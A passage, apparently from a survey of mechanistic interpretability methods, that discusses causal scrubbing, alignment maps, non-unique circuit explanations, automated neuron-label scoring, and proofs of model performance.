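In the OR example, if the base is (1, 0, 7) and the source is (8, 0, 4), the algorithm's answer for the base is "false". Replacing A's variable with its value from the source changes the answer to "true", so copying A's activation from the source should change the network's answer too. Causal scrubbing would never make this swap, because A's variable has different values on the two inputs. It tests whether swaps that should be harmless are harmless, whereas interchange interventions also test whether other swaps change the output as predicted.

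The difference matters for vague explanations. If an explanation treats every part as carrying all the information about the input, causal scrubbing makes no swaps and the explanation passes. Interchange interventions test the same explanation's predictions about what happens after a swap, which can be wrong. A commenter on Redwood Research's post suggested adding swaps that should change the behavior. One of the researchers replied that this might be a good idea, but that such swaps could push the model so far from its normal states that even a correct explanation would fail.

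Causal scrubbing is stricter in another respect, because it gives each path through the model its own inputs, which can create combinations that interventions on the ordinary network cannot. But it compares average performance, so errors in opposite directions can cancel, whereas interchange intervention accuracy counts every wrong output. An explanation can therefore pass either test and fail the other.

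*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that a good match between outputs also does not show where the network represents each variable. A stricter definition, constructive causal abstraction, requires the researcher to divide the network into separate blocks, one for each of the algorithm's variables, and leave any remaining parts unused. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* acknowledges that a researcher who tests the wrong blocks may miss a structure that exists. Low accuracy can therefore mean either that the algorithm is wrong or that the researcher tested the wrong blocks.

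An overall accuracy of 80% might mean that an explanation works for four kinds of input and fails completely for a fifth. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) test pairs of inputs and use the results to separate inputs where the explanation works from those where it fails. Researchers can then look for what distinguishes the two groups, which is more useful than a single score.

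### Maps that can fit any algorithm

A network may not store each variable in its own set of neurons. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, a reversible function $\phi$ that translates activations into new coordinates. They swap the coordinates that supposedly hold the variable, then translate back:

$$h_{\text{new}} = \phi^{-1}\big(\text{swap}(\phi(h_{\text{base}}), \phi(h_{\text{source}}))\big)$$

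Distributed alignment search, the method behind the disputed directions in GPT-2, uses a rotation for $\phi$ and so assumes that the network stores variables along straight directions. The definition of causal abstraction does not require that assumption, and some researchers suspect that networks store some information in more complicated ways.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without the assumption. They proved that if $\phi$ can be any reversible function, then any algorithm for a task counts as an abstraction of any network that solves it, given five conditions:

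- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- No layer loses information about the input, so different inputs always give different activations.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
- The network has enough neurons and layers to match the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the map can compute the algorithm's output itself. Each activation identifies its input, so the map has all the information it needs to determine what the algorithm would output after a swap. Every output has an activation that produces it, so the map can translate the swapped coordinates back into an activation that makes the network produce the algorithm's output. The network need not contain anything like the algorithm's steps.

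Sutter and colleagues then tested whether a map could learn to do this in practice. For one task, they trained a small network to take four lists of numbers and decide whether the first two and the last two either both match or both differ. They then looked in the network for two algorithms that compare lists as an intermediate step. With linear maps, accuracy fell substantially in the third layer, which would normally suggest that the intermediate results were no longer there in a usable form. With flexible maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. The most flexible map still reached more than 80% accuracy on a network with random weights.

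A third algorithm, which copies the first list and does everything else in a single step, stayed near 50% with every type of map. Further experiments suggested that the network contains the first list but that the map was not powerful enough to use it, so this result doesn't refute the theorem.

The results for name completion were more extreme. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, the order of the names, which was either ABAB ("Mary and John … Mary gave a drink to") or ABBA ("Mary and John … John gave a drink to"). Its output was the name that should come next. Sutter and colleagues looked for this algorithm in Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights. Only the 160-million and 410-million versions learn the task during training. Yet with a flexible map, accuracy was 100% on models of every size with random weights.

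Sutter and colleagues caution that the theorem only proves that a suitable map exists. Such a map might be extremely overfitted, and it may not be learnable from limited data or work on new inputs. The experiments are more worrying because they measured accuracy on examples held out from training. But these examples had the same structure as the training ones, so the results don't show how well the maps would work on other kinds of sentences.

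Linear maps were a much better guide to what the model had learned. Sutter and colleagues tracked the 410-million-weight model during training and found that it began to learn the task around step 3,000. An eight-layer flexible map was nearly perfect throughout, even before training. The linear map's accuracy rose with the model's performance and approached 100% only at the end. In this experiment, the randomized control would have shown that the flexible map's accuracy did not depend on training, without undermining the linear result.

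Causal scrubbing avoids the most direct form of this problem because it exchanges whole activations between inputs with the same meaning, rather than learning a map that could do the computation itself. But researchers can redraw the model graph, for instance by splitting an activation into one direction and a remainder. If they search for the split that gives the best score, they regain some of the freedom that a learned map provides.

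One reply to Sutter and colleagues would be to keep using linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that uses a non-linear representation of a causal variable, although researchers had found non-linear "onion" representations in small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. The lack of examples from large models is only a weak reason to prefer linear maps, because researchers who search mainly with linear methods are unlikely to find non-linear representations.

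Another option is to allow flexible maps but control for their power. Sutter and colleagues compare this to an older debate about probes, in which the concern was that a powerful probe can learn a property by itself instead of revealing that the network uses it. Researchers proposed remedies such as measuring how much a probe can memorize or weighing its accuracy against its complexity, but they never agreed on how powerful a probe should be. They haven't agreed on how powerful an alignment map should be either.

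*Parasite Features* (2026) shows, in theory and in experiments, that even some linear maps can link causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the variable a researcher is looking for. On harder tasks, rotations failed to recover meaningful representations, so a researcher may have good reason to try a more flexible map, but these maps made false discoveries more likely. In a test of subject-verb agreement, a more flexible map could make the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural.

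## When several explanations fit the same network

Sutter and colleagues showed that, with a flexible enough alignment map, very different algorithms can all appear to be the one a network uses. Rival explanations can also pass stricter tests. The underlying problem is identifiability, a term from statistics. A quantity is identifiable if the evidence, under stated assumptions, allows only one value for it. If you know only that two numbers add up to 10, you can't work out either number, however precisely you measure the sum. An explanation of a network is identifiable if no incompatible explanation meets the same criteria.

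Passing a test is stronger evidence for an explanation when fewer rival explanations would also pass. Suppose ten explanations seem equally likely, exactly one is true, and the true one is sure to pass. If only one passes, it must be the true one. If five pass, each has a 20% chance of being true, and if all ten pass, the test hasn't narrowed the choice at all. A researcher who tests only a favorite explanation and sees it pass can't tell how many of the others would pass too.

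### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, point out that circuit researchers usually write about "the circuit" for a behavior, as if there could be only one. To test whether a behavior has only one circuit, they trained networks small enough for a computer to list the possible explanations. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

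They searched in two ways, matching the two main ways researchers work. The first was to find a circuit and then interpret it. They listed every subset of the network's neurons and connections and kept those that gave the right answers with everything else removed. They then labeled each neuron in the remaining circuits with a logic gate, such as AND or OR. For the labels to be consistent, applying a neuron's gate to the values assigned to the neurons before it had to give the value assigned to its actual activation.

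The other way was to choose the algorithm first and then locate it in the network. The researchers wrote XOR as a logical formula with intermediate steps, looked for neurons that might hold the result of each step, and tested every match with interchange interventions. A match passed only if the network and the formula gave the same output after every swap.

In the main example, 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly, and each had about 536 consistent sets of labels on average. In the other search, the researchers tried only two formulas, but both passed, in a total of 159 different places.

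As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labeled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches between a formula and a set of neurons rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one labeled circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one such match. The researchers skipped circuits that kept most of the network, so the true number of circuits is higher.

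XOR is unusually easy to explain in many ways, because it has only four inputs and a network can have far more neurons than it needs to compute it. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell, but going beyond four gates didn't reduce it noticeably further. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, searched its last few layers, and found 3,209 working circuits. So the problem isn't limited to logic gates, but these experiments can't show how common it is in language models.

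### One circuit with 24 sets of labels

The large totals don't show how much the explanations disagree. For another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 sets of labels for one circuit. This circuit has two neurons in the first hidden layer (P and Q here) and two in the second (R and S). The cutoffs between "yes" and "no" in their list imply this pattern of activations:

| Inputs | P and Q | R | S | Correct output |
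|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | high | middle | middle | 0 |
| Exactly one is 1 | middle | low | high | 1 |
| Both 1 | low | high | low | 0 |

Each neuron has three levels, but a logic gate has only two values, so the analyst has to decide where to divide the levels. If the middle level of P counts as "yes", P means "not both". If it counts as "no", P means "neither". The same goes for Q. The circuit needs one neuron of each kind, because "exactly one" means "not both, and not neither". But the circuit works equally well on paper with P as "not both" and Q as "neither", or the other way around.

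In the second layer, R can mean "the inputs are equal" or "both", and S can mean "exactly one" or "not both". Three of the four combinations allow the output to be XOR. The fourth, with R as "both" and S as "not both", does not, because it gives the same labels when both inputs are 0 as when exactly one is 1.

That makes six (two times three) substantially different sets of labels. The other 18 differ from these only in what a gate would do with input combinations that never occur. For example, "P or Q" and "copy P" give the same result whenever P is "not both" and Q is "neither", because Q is never true without P. The published totals therefore overstate how many explanations differ about what the circuit does on its four inputs.

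Some of the six explanations still contradict each other. In one, R detects equal inputs and the output reverses R, so S plays no part. In another, S detects that exactly one input is 1 and the output copies S, so R plays no part. Both give the right answer every time. A researcher could test them by overwriting R with its activation from another input. This should sometimes change the output if the output depends only on R, but never if it depends only on S. The consistency check involves no such intervention, so both explanations pass it.

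Interventions narrowed down the explanations for the same network. Of 56 formulas for XOR, only four passed the interchange test, in a total of 12 places. In all 12, Q holds "both" or its opposite, which favors one of the two ways to label P and Q. But "at least one" or its opposite could be in either P or the layer's third neuron, which the 24 sets of labels leave out.

Some of this ambiguity also comes from requiring yes-or-no labels. An analyst who allowed three values could say that P and Q both encode how many inputs are 1, without choosing a cutoff.

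### Too little evidence, or too many pathways

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues distinguish two reasons why several explanations can fit. One is underspecification, which means that the data don't determine which explanation is correct. In the earlier football example, "football scores" and "two numbers joined by a dash" both fit the top 20 passages. Underspecification mainly affects methods that look for patterns in activations, such as probes and sparse autoencoders. The proposed remedy is to allow fewer kinds of explanation, for instance by limiting how complex a probe can be.

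A network's behavior is overdetermined when several pathways can each produce it on their own. This mainly affects causal methods such as ablation and circuit discovery, and the proposed remedy is to intervene in more ways. Restricting the explanations may not help, as a small example shows.

A network takes an input $X$, which is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, $A$ and $B$, each copy $X$, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. To test one of the four possible circuits, a researcher sets the parts outside it to 0. The researcher can then run the circuit normally, or force $A$ or $B$ to 1 while the input is 0.

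| Circuit | Right on normal inputs? | Output when $X=0$ and $A$ is forced to 1 | Output when $X=0$ and $B$ is forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither part | No | 0 | 0 |
| $A$ only | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| $B$ only | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| $A$ and $B$ | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| *The full network* | | 1 | 1 |

Three circuits pass the usual faithfulness test. A researcher who prefers the smallest is left with two, and cannot use simplicity to choose between them because $A$ and $B$ are interchangeable. Worse, the researcher has ruled out the only circuit that matches the network in every column. The two forced values are enough to identify that circuit, and Wang and colleagues' completeness test would also reject the two smaller ones.

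In this example, the researcher knew in advance where the two pathways were. In a large network, a second pathway may operate only on some inputs, and finding an intervention that reveals it may take most of the effort. Still, if one of the candidate explanations is exactly right, more tests can only rule out its rivals.

### Rival explanations in language models

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) looked for overdetermination in three small language models, using two-step questions such as one that goes from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris. For each question a model could answer, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question about the first step alone. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the intermediate answer ("France") to the right one.

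With 12 neurons there are only 4,096 possible subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. Changing the preferred answer rarely required the full set, and sometimes one neuron was enough. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. Two researchers could each have found a different one of these subsets and presented it as the neurons responsible.

Separate subsets of this kind existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's confidence in its original answer was lower, compared with 4 of the 13 where it was higher. However, Yavuz chose the dividing line between lower and higher confidence after seeing results from one of the models, and describes the finding as exploratory. Patching activations from an unrelated two-step question also weakened the right answer considerably, so patching some of these neurons may simply disrupt the model, even if they don't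 supply "France".

Another of Yavuz's experiments shows how a different intervention can separate two explanations. The model had to choose the right capital from two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced its preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. This loss would occur if the selected neurons carried information about the particular country, but also if they supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needs for any question of this form. When Yavuz replaced their activations with those from other questions about capitals, the preference hardly changed, which supports the constant-signal explanation.

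Different circuits can implement the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) varied the inputs for a fixed task in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion weights. It found circuits with different parts that were functionally interchangeable, and concluded that non-unique explanations also occur outside toy models. Mahale, by contrast, found that the circuits from different analyses of name completion were not interchangeable. This difference may be because Mahale varied the analysis rather than just the inputs. In either case, readers can't tell from a single published circuit which of its parts another reasonable analysis would have replaced.

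### Two explanations of group multiplication

Researchers have also published conflicting explanations of the same kind of network without looking for competing ones. The network has only one hidden layer. It receives two shuffles of five cards and must output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other. The 120 possible shuffles form the permutation group $S_5$, and combining two of them is called multiplication.

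Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explained it with representation theory, a branch of mathematics that describes shuffles as matrices (grids of numbers). Each shuffle $a$ gets a matrix $\rho(a)$, chosen so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. According to their explanation, the network looks up $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiplies them to get $\rho(ab)$, and compares the result with every possible answer $c$. The score for $c$ is

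$$\operatorname{tr}\big(\rho(ab)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big)$$

where $c^{-1}$ undoes $c$ and $\operatorname{tr}$ adds up the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. This sum is largest when $c^{-1}$ undoes exactly what $a$ and $b$ did together, that is, when $c = ab$.

The evidence looked strong. The formula for two kinds of matrix accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the network's output scores, and keeping only that part of the scores reduced the loss by 70%. The same two kinds accounted for nearly everything in the input weights. In the hidden layer, removing the directions for the main kind of $\rho(ab)$ raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55, worse than random guessing, while removing the directions for $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$ did not increase it. Chughtai and colleagues found similar patterns for seven groups and two types of network.

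They did not show how the hidden layer multiplies the matrices. Any network that gets the answer right must contain information about the combined shuffle before its last step, so finding $\rho(ab)$ there is weaker evidence for matrix multiplication than it may seem.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same kind of network and reached a different conclusion. They noticed that most neurons took only a few distinct values, which depended on sets of shuffles called cosets. One such set contains all the shuffles that move the card in position 5 to position 1.

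Here is how a neuron could check whether two shuffles together make that move. The first shuffle takes the card from position 5 to some position $j$. The second takes a card to position 1 from some position $k$. The card ends up in position 1 only if $j$ and $k$ are the same. In an example from the paper, the neuron adds two numbers:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number for $j$ | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
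| Number for $k$ | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The sum is zero exactly when the positions match. The neuron then turns negative sums into zero, so a positive activation means the card did not end up in position 1. Other neurons cover the negative sums and other pairs of positions, and together they rule out every wrong answer, so no part of the network has to multiply matrices.

Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on this task. In 126 of them, removing the neurons that did not fit the coset pattern left accuracy unchanged. Reversing the sign of both numbers a neuron adds also did no harm, but reversing only one reduced accuracy to zero, as their explanation predicts. When they made the neurons output the absolute value of negative sums instead of zero, the loss fell, which they say the matrix explanation would not have predicted. They also argue that the network's scores resemble those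 from the matrix formula because counting the cosets two shuffles share gives similar numbers.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that the coset explanation had gaps too, although the case for replacing the matrix explanation with it had looked good. (This is a different Wu from the one who defended distributed alignment search.) Many choices of numbers add up to zero for matching positions, but some also come close to zero for positions that don't match, and a network with those numbers would make mistakes. The coset explanation doesn't account for why the network's numbers avoid this. Wu and colleagues also repeated the interventions on a network for which they knew the coset explanation could not hold, and the results went in the same direction. So although the interventions could have refuted the explanation,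 passing them supported it only weakly.

Both groups had described real patterns, since all the networks that Wu and colleagues examined had neurons that matched the matrices and the cosets. Their own explanation combines these patterns through a small set of points that the matrices only rearrange. For shuffles of four cards, the points can be the corners of a tetrahedron, which each matrix turns or reflects onto itself. Each neuron corresponds to a pair of points, and the network needs neurons for all the pairs. This also explains why networks in the earlier results learned one kind of matrix more often than another of the same size. The kind learned more often needs only five points and so $5^2 = 25$ neurons, while the other needs ten points and 100 neurons.

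To compare the explanations, Wu and colleagues tried to turn each into a proof of a network's minimum accuracy. For 100 networks trained on $S_5$, the proofs based on the coset explanation guaranteed 0% accuracy every time. Those based on the new explanation guaranteed 50.4% on average, and at least 95% for 45 of the networks. The 0% result doesn't refute the coset explanation, since turning it into a proof may have lost information. The new explanation also has gaps. Many of the networks with poor guarantees lacked some of the pairs or combined them differently, and Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of the networks they trained.

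### One true mechanism or any useful explanation

Researchers disagree about whether it matters that several explanations fit. Some believe that a network runs one particular algorithm, so if incompatible explanations pass, the criteria must be too loose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who use the group multiplication dispute as their main example, propose choosing between explanations by qualities that they consider signs of truth. These include simplicity, success on new observations, and being "hard to vary". They call an explanation $E$ hard to vary if no small edit to it would increase

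$$\log P(x_T \mid E) - k(E)$$

where $x_T$ is the data it was fitted to and $k(E)$ measures its complexity.

This criterion rules out two of the four formulas that passed for the XOR network, because each contains an unnecessary step. Deleting that step gives a simpler formula that fits just as well. The other two describe the same algorithm in different words ("not both, and at least one" and "not both or neither"), so only one algorithm remains, although the criterion doesn't determine which neuron holds "at least one".

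But an explanation can be simpler than its rivals because it leaves out something real, like the circuits with only $A$ or only $B$. There may also be no single right explanation. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that interpretations can't be unique, because they depend on how much detail the researcher chooses to describe. Supporters of a single mechanism can reply that a coarse description and a detailed one don't have to conflict. This reply doesn't cover explanations at the same level of detail that place the same step in different neurons.

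Others accept any explanation that lets people predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues see this attitude in the dispute over distributed alignment search, in which the method's inventors defended a direction partly because patching it had the predicted effect. Méloux and colleagues also compare the situation to classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate in two ways that posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions, so either formulation can be used to launch a rocket.

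Rival explanations of a network are rarely that closely matched. They may give the same predictions for every case tested so far but differ on a new one. In the small example, someone who believes the circuit contains only $A$ would predict every normal output correctly. But if they disabled $A$ to stop the network from ever outputting 1, the outputs would stay the same because of $B$. An explanation of name completion that included only the three name movers would have failed in the same way, because of the backup heads. Someone who wants to control a network therefore needs evidence that rules out any rival explanation under which their planned change would have a different effect.

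Méloux and colleagues, who lean toward the practical view, propose that researchers state which questions an explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation they allow, and how they measure errors. Once they have done so, whether only one explanation fits is a matter of fact, and if several fit, researchers should report them all. For the small network, given only its normal outputs, they should report that $A$ alone, $B$ alone, and both together are all consistent with the data. Researchers could still choose questions that favor the explanation they already prefer, but readers could see this choice.

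## Predicting behavior that was not used to build the explanation

Researchers can choose between rival explanations by writing down what each one implies about held-out behavior and then testing the network. Held-out behavior is behavior on inputs or interventions that were not used to build the explanation. These predictions can't benefit from hindsight because the researchers don't yet know the results.

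Testing an explanation on new behavior no longer protects against hindsight if the prediction fails and researchers revise the explanation until it passes on the same data, because they have then fitted it to those data as well. The account of induction heads that researchers revised four times had this problem. The prediction must also be one that could easily have been wrong. GPT-2 small assigns a higher probability to the right name than to the wrong one in more than 99% of name-completion sentences, so correctly predicting "Mary" in another one adds almost no support for an explanation.

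Predictions tend to get harder the further they go from the original data. Here is a rough ranking for name completion, from easiest to hardest:

| Prediction about | Example | What the explanation has to get right |
|---|---|---|
| New inputs of the same kind | The logit difference for new names in a familiar template | Patterns in these particular sentences |
| New kinds of input | How often the model is wrong when there are three people | Which of the patterns hold elsewhere |
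| New interventions | The score for "store" when the name movers have to attend to "store" | What a part does with its input |
| Failures nobody had noticed | A specific, ordinary-looking sentence that the model will get wrong | Where the mechanism breaks down |

### Scoring labels by predicted activations

Predictions of the easiest kind are cheap enough to automate. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, labeled and scored 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL in three steps:

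1. GPT-4 read the texts on which a neuron was most active, along with the activation on each token, and wrote a short label.
2. GPT-4 then acted as a simulator. Given only the label and some evaluation texts, it predicted the neuron's activation on each token.
3. The researchers calculated the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

If $a_t$ is the real activation on token $t$, $\hat a_t$ is the predicted one, and a bar marks an average, the score is

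$$\frac{\sum_t (\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})(a_t-\bar a)}{\sqrt{\sum_t(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t(a_t-\bar a)^2}}$$

It is 1 if the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the activations, and about 0 if the two are unrelated.

OpenAI reported in a summary of the same title that the vast majority of labels scored poorly, although more than 1,000 neurons had labels scoring at least 0.8. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) report in *Automated Interpretability* that the average for neurons in layer 10 was 0.147, and that scores fell in later layers and in larger models. Bills and colleagues raised the average in that layer to 0.718 by searching for directions that were easier to label than single neurons. But the search adjusts each direction to improve its score, so a high score is less impressive for these directions than for an untuned neuron.

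Bills and colleagues also ran a causal version of the test, replacing the neuron's activations with the simulator's predictions while the model ran. Let $D_{\text{label}}$ be the average change this makes to the model's next-token probabilities, and $D_{\text{mean}}$ the change from using the neuron's average activation instead. The score is $1 - D_{\text{label}}/D_{\text{mean}}$, which is 1 if the predictions are a perfect substitute and 0 if they are no better than the average. This took a lot of compute, so they mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable proxy.

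OpenAI warned that the labels only describe a correlation between text and activations, so even high-scoring labels could do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text. The labels also don't describe a neuron's effects. A neuron that is active on periods might cause the model to capitalize the next word, or it might help count sentences.

### What the high scores missed

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8. For each label, they used GPT-3.5 to list 20 words or phrases that fit it and write a sentence containing each. They also searched a large text collection for passages that activated the neuron, and used GPT-3.5 to judge whether each fit the label.

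On average, the neurons were active on only 64% of the examples that fit their labels, and the labels fit only 50% of the examples that activated the neurons. For instance, a neuron labeled "days of the week" was inactive on "Thursday" in one test sentence but active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. The labels averaged 0.56 on a measure that combines the two percentages, while labels paired with random neurons got zero, so the labels carried some information about the neurons.

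Within this group, the combined measure had a correlation of −0.1 with the original score. All 300 labels had scored between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range tends to weaken any correlation. The original score may still be useful for separating decent labels from terrible ones, but it evidently wasn't useful for finding the best of the decent ones.

Huang and colleagues explain how a bad label can get a high score. Bills and colleagues calculated the score from ten texts, five that strongly activated the neuron and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" but has the label "the years 2000 and 2001". The label correctly predicts the neuron's response to the first five texts, which all contain "2000". Only a random text containing "2001" could reveal the mistake. If one text in a thousand contains it, the chance that at least one of the five random texts does is $1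 - 0.999^5$, or about 0.5%. So the label will almost always get a perfect score, even though half of it is wrong. Huang and colleagues' test would catch the error because it uses examples of the label, and about half of them would be "2001".

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons help the model use the concepts in their labels. For example, the model should complete "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". If some neurons carry the year, replacing their activations with those from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to "2001". They ran such tests for numbers, verbs, time expressions and places. Except for numbers, the neurons with the best-scoring labels for a concept had about as much effect as random neurons.

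Neurons chosen by measuring how closely their activations followed the concept had far more effect, so the labels had identified the wrong neurons when better ones were available. Labeling single neurons was also part of the problem. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing just one neuron changed the answer, so even a perfect label might have failed this test.

Other labels are too vague to be proven wrong. For example, it is unclear whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" predicts activity on a question mark, so a sympathetic reader could count either result as a success. More than 30% of the labels contain the phrase "related to".

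### Label scores in 2026

Researchers still use the correlation. *NeuronScope* (2026) calculates it on held-out texts and treats it as a measure of a label's faithfulness. Other researchers ask a language model easier questions, such as whether a text activates the feature (detection) or whether the tokens marked in a text are the ones that activate it (fuzzing).

van der Ben and colleagues compared how much these scores depend on the feature and how much on the way researchers run the test. For the correlation score in Pythia-160M, the random choice of example texts accounted for 59% of the variation, and the type of autoencoder for less than 7%. The average score ranged from 0.567 to 0.705 depending on the text collection. Rewording a label made little difference to this score, which is reassuring, since the meaning hadn't changed. Fuzzing scores did change with the wording. If one paper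 reports an average of 0.70 and another 0.60, the difference may therefore come from the texts.

Rare triggers also remain a problem. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a feature that responds only to mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up 0.01% of tokens. A random sample will probably contain neither, in which case it can't test the label. They also object to averages that weight every feature equally. In the autoencoders they examined, the ten most frequently active features, out of thousands, typically supplied 7.8% of the total activation on an input. The features that contributed most were also harder to interpret than the rest, so a good average can hide bad labels on the features that matter most.

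### Predictions about edits, rhymes and failures

Predicting when a neuron will be active is a modest goal. If researchers know where and how a model does something, they should also be able to predict what happens when they change the model.

If models recall facts in particular MLP layers, as patching had suggested, those layers should be the best place to edit a fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this fact by fact in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights. The patching results barely helped predict which layer to edit. They could change a fact by editing layers where patching had found little sign of that fact.

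Patching may still have found the right layers, since an edit might work by overriding the fact in a later layer without changing where it is stored. But the most obvious practical consequence of the claim that "the fact is stored here" didn't follow.

A failed expectation can also strengthen an explanation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. They expected the model to improvise most of the second line and look for a rhyme only at the end. Instead, features for possible rhymes, such as "rabbit", were active before the second line began. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit", and when they inserted "green", it wrote a line that led up to that word.

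The researchers thought of the planning explanation only after seeing the active features, so at first it was plausible only in hindsight. The interventions then tested it. If the features had been mere associations with the first line, changing them should not have led the model to build a different sentence around a different last word. The researchers also had no prior attachment to the explanation, which makes wishful interpretation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

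The hardest kind of prediction uses a mechanism to find a failure. Wang and colleagues did this when they repeated "Mary" to confuse GPT-2 small, although someone could have thought of those sentences without knowing the circuit. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) give a more specific example in their study of how a model counts characters to decide where to break a line. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) write in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* that Gurnee's team used the attention patterns to propose a specific way the mechanism could fail, and built a "visual illusion" for the model based on that proposal.

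Examples like this are persuasive because few other explanations would have suggested the same input. But they need a control, because many strange insertions might disrupt a model. The result supports the explanation only if the input it picks out does more damage than similar inputs that should be harmless if the explanation is right. Wang and colleagues' extra "John" was such a control.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

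Researchers cannot pick convenient examples when a prediction covers every possible input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) made predictions of this kind for 151 transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, which they trained to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. In their explanation, the head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it.

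Gross and colleagues used the explanation to write programs that read a network's weights and calculate a lower bound on its accuracy over all $64^4$ sequences, about 16.8 million. A mathematical proof shows that the bound never exceeds the true accuracy. Wherever the explanation leaves something out, the programs substitute the most damaging value possible. Gross and colleagues compare this to ablation, which substitutes zero, an average or a random value instead.

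| Proof | What it uses | Average guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | No explanation: it runs every sequence | 99.92% | $2^{47}$ (141 trillion) |
| Cubic | The separate paths through the network | 95.31% | $2^{25}$ (34 million) |
| Sub-cubic | The whole explanation | 70.2% | $2^{21}$ (2 million) |

The cubic proof saves so much work because it checks only sequences with at most three different numbers. If a network of this type is right on the relevant ones, it must also be right on sequences with more different numbers. The sub-cubic proof saves even more work by treating all sufficiently small numbers as a group, since the head gives them little attention.

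Brute force gives the best bound without any understanding of the network, so the bound alone can't measure how good an explanation is. A good explanation gives a tight bound with little computation or, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi put it, combines accuracy with simplicity. Gross and colleagues found some evidence that more accurate explanations give tighter bounds for the same proof length. Some of their proofs treat the preference for larger numbers as the only pattern in the head's attention. Across the 151 networks, these proofs tended to give tighter bounds where that description was closer to the truth.

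A proof can fail even when the network is always right. In a made-up example, two parts of a network depend on the same input number. They add 10 and −9 to the right answer's lead over the wrong one for one value of the input, and −10 and 11 for another. The lead is 1 in both cases, so the network gets both right. But a proof that bounds each part separately must use the lowest contribution from each, −10 and −9, which gives a lead of −19 and guarantees nothing. The sub-cubic proof includes a step that reduces this kind of loss, and without that step the bound falls from 70.2% to 34.9%.

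This is also the main obstacle to proofs about larger networks. Every approximation leaves small errors, often with no pattern that anyone can describe. If 100 errors of size 1 have random signs, their sum is typically around 10, but a proof that can't rule out the worst case has to allow for 100. When Gross and colleagues approximated several of the network's matrices one by one, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the bound became useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up, in which case a better understanding of the network wouldn't help. One alternative would be to estimate what typically happens instead of proving a guarantee.

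Later work has extended the approach to somewhat harder cases. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) uses a formal proof to explain an MLP that earlier accounts of clock arithmetic left unexplained. Wu and colleagues also used proofs to compare explanations of group multiplication. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) argues that crosscoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but share their features across layers, should suit such proofs better, although it leaves the formal proof for its own model to future work.

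### Deciding in advance what counts as failure

In *Towards Falsifiable Interpretability Research* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos criticized a tendency to build intuitions instead of stating falsifiable hypotheses. Lee and colleagues report that Leavitt and Morcos particularly had in mind attention heat maps and pictures of a network's components. Such visualizations can help researchers think, but they often just redescribe the behavior.

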